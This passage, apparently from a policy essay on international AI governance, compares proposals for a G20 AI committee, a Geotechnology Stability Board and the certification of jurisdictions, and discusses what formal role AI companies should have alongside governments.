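Several researchers have proposed adapting what the G7 and G20 had already created. In 2020 Thorsten Jelinek, Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi proposed a G20 coordinating committee for the governance of AI. It would bring together the work of governments, standards bodies, companies and researchers, and look for gaps between them. They chose the G20 because it included the largest economies and had just endorsed AI principles.

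The events of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against placing such a committee inside the G20. According to Romero and Patrick, the United States deleted all the earlier documents from the group's website on the day it took over the site. Given American opposition to new AI bodies, a committee that each chair had to renew might not have survived the year. Its supporters could reply that it should have a secretariat outside the G20, as one has protected the Financial Stability Board from changes of chair.

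In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The AI Power Paradox*, political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board. National regulators and standards bodies would use it to watch for disruption from AI and co-ordinate the response. Bremmer and Suleyman also called for a scientific panel on AI and an arrangement between the United States and China similar to arms control.

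The central banks and regulators on the Financial Stability Board can order banks in their own countries to raise more capital. Most of the government institutes that test AI models have no comparable authority over developers. A technology board of these institutes could still usefully compare findings and warn ministers, but it would have much less influence than the Financial Stability Board until more governments give their institutes legal powers.

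Robert Trager and eleven colleagues proposed a stronger mechanism in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions by checking whether each government supervised its AI developers properly, rather than inspecting the companies itself. Members could then ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions. The United States similarly refuses new routes to airlines from countries whose aviation regulators fail its safety review.

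The scheme would use the same kind of pressure as the FATF, but that pressure would be harder to apply. A customs officer cannot see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a gearbox. A more serious problem is that no country could do without American AI products, so the other members would have no credible penalty unless the United States joined as a founder. An AI body would probably treat its largest member as gently as the FATF has treated the G7 countries.

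Certification would still be useful against smaller havens. If a developer moved to a country with no supervision to escape the rules, the members could deny it chips and customers. Certifying jurisdictions instead of states might also solve the problem of Taiwan, which belongs to the FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific under the name "Chinese Taipei", alongside China.

### Companies at the table

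The question of whom to include also applies to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so in practice their consent matters more than that of most governments. Company heads sat with the leaders at Evian and addressed the ministers at Chapel Hill.

Bremmer and Suleyman argued that governments should give technology companies a formal role in negotiations, because the companies control the systems and know them best. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, so he had a conflict of interest, but the companies' knowledge is still a good reason to include them.

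A company's knowledge of AI is a better reason to consult it than to give it a vote. A company that helps decide how much testing a model needs is also helping to set its own costs, and perhaps those of a smaller competitor. The choice of guests matters too, and no Chinese developer was on the guest list at the Evian summit. A government that attends can at least claim to speak for its citizens, including those who might lose their jobs or be harmed by an accident, while a chief executive answers to shareholders.

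Since 1919, the International Labour Organization has let employers take part in writing labour standards without being able to pass one alone. Each country sends four delegates, two from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes separately. A similar body for AI would have to decide which groups should have votes to balance those of the developers. Trade unions, hospitals, banks and independent safety researchers would all have a claim, as would users in countries that have no developers.
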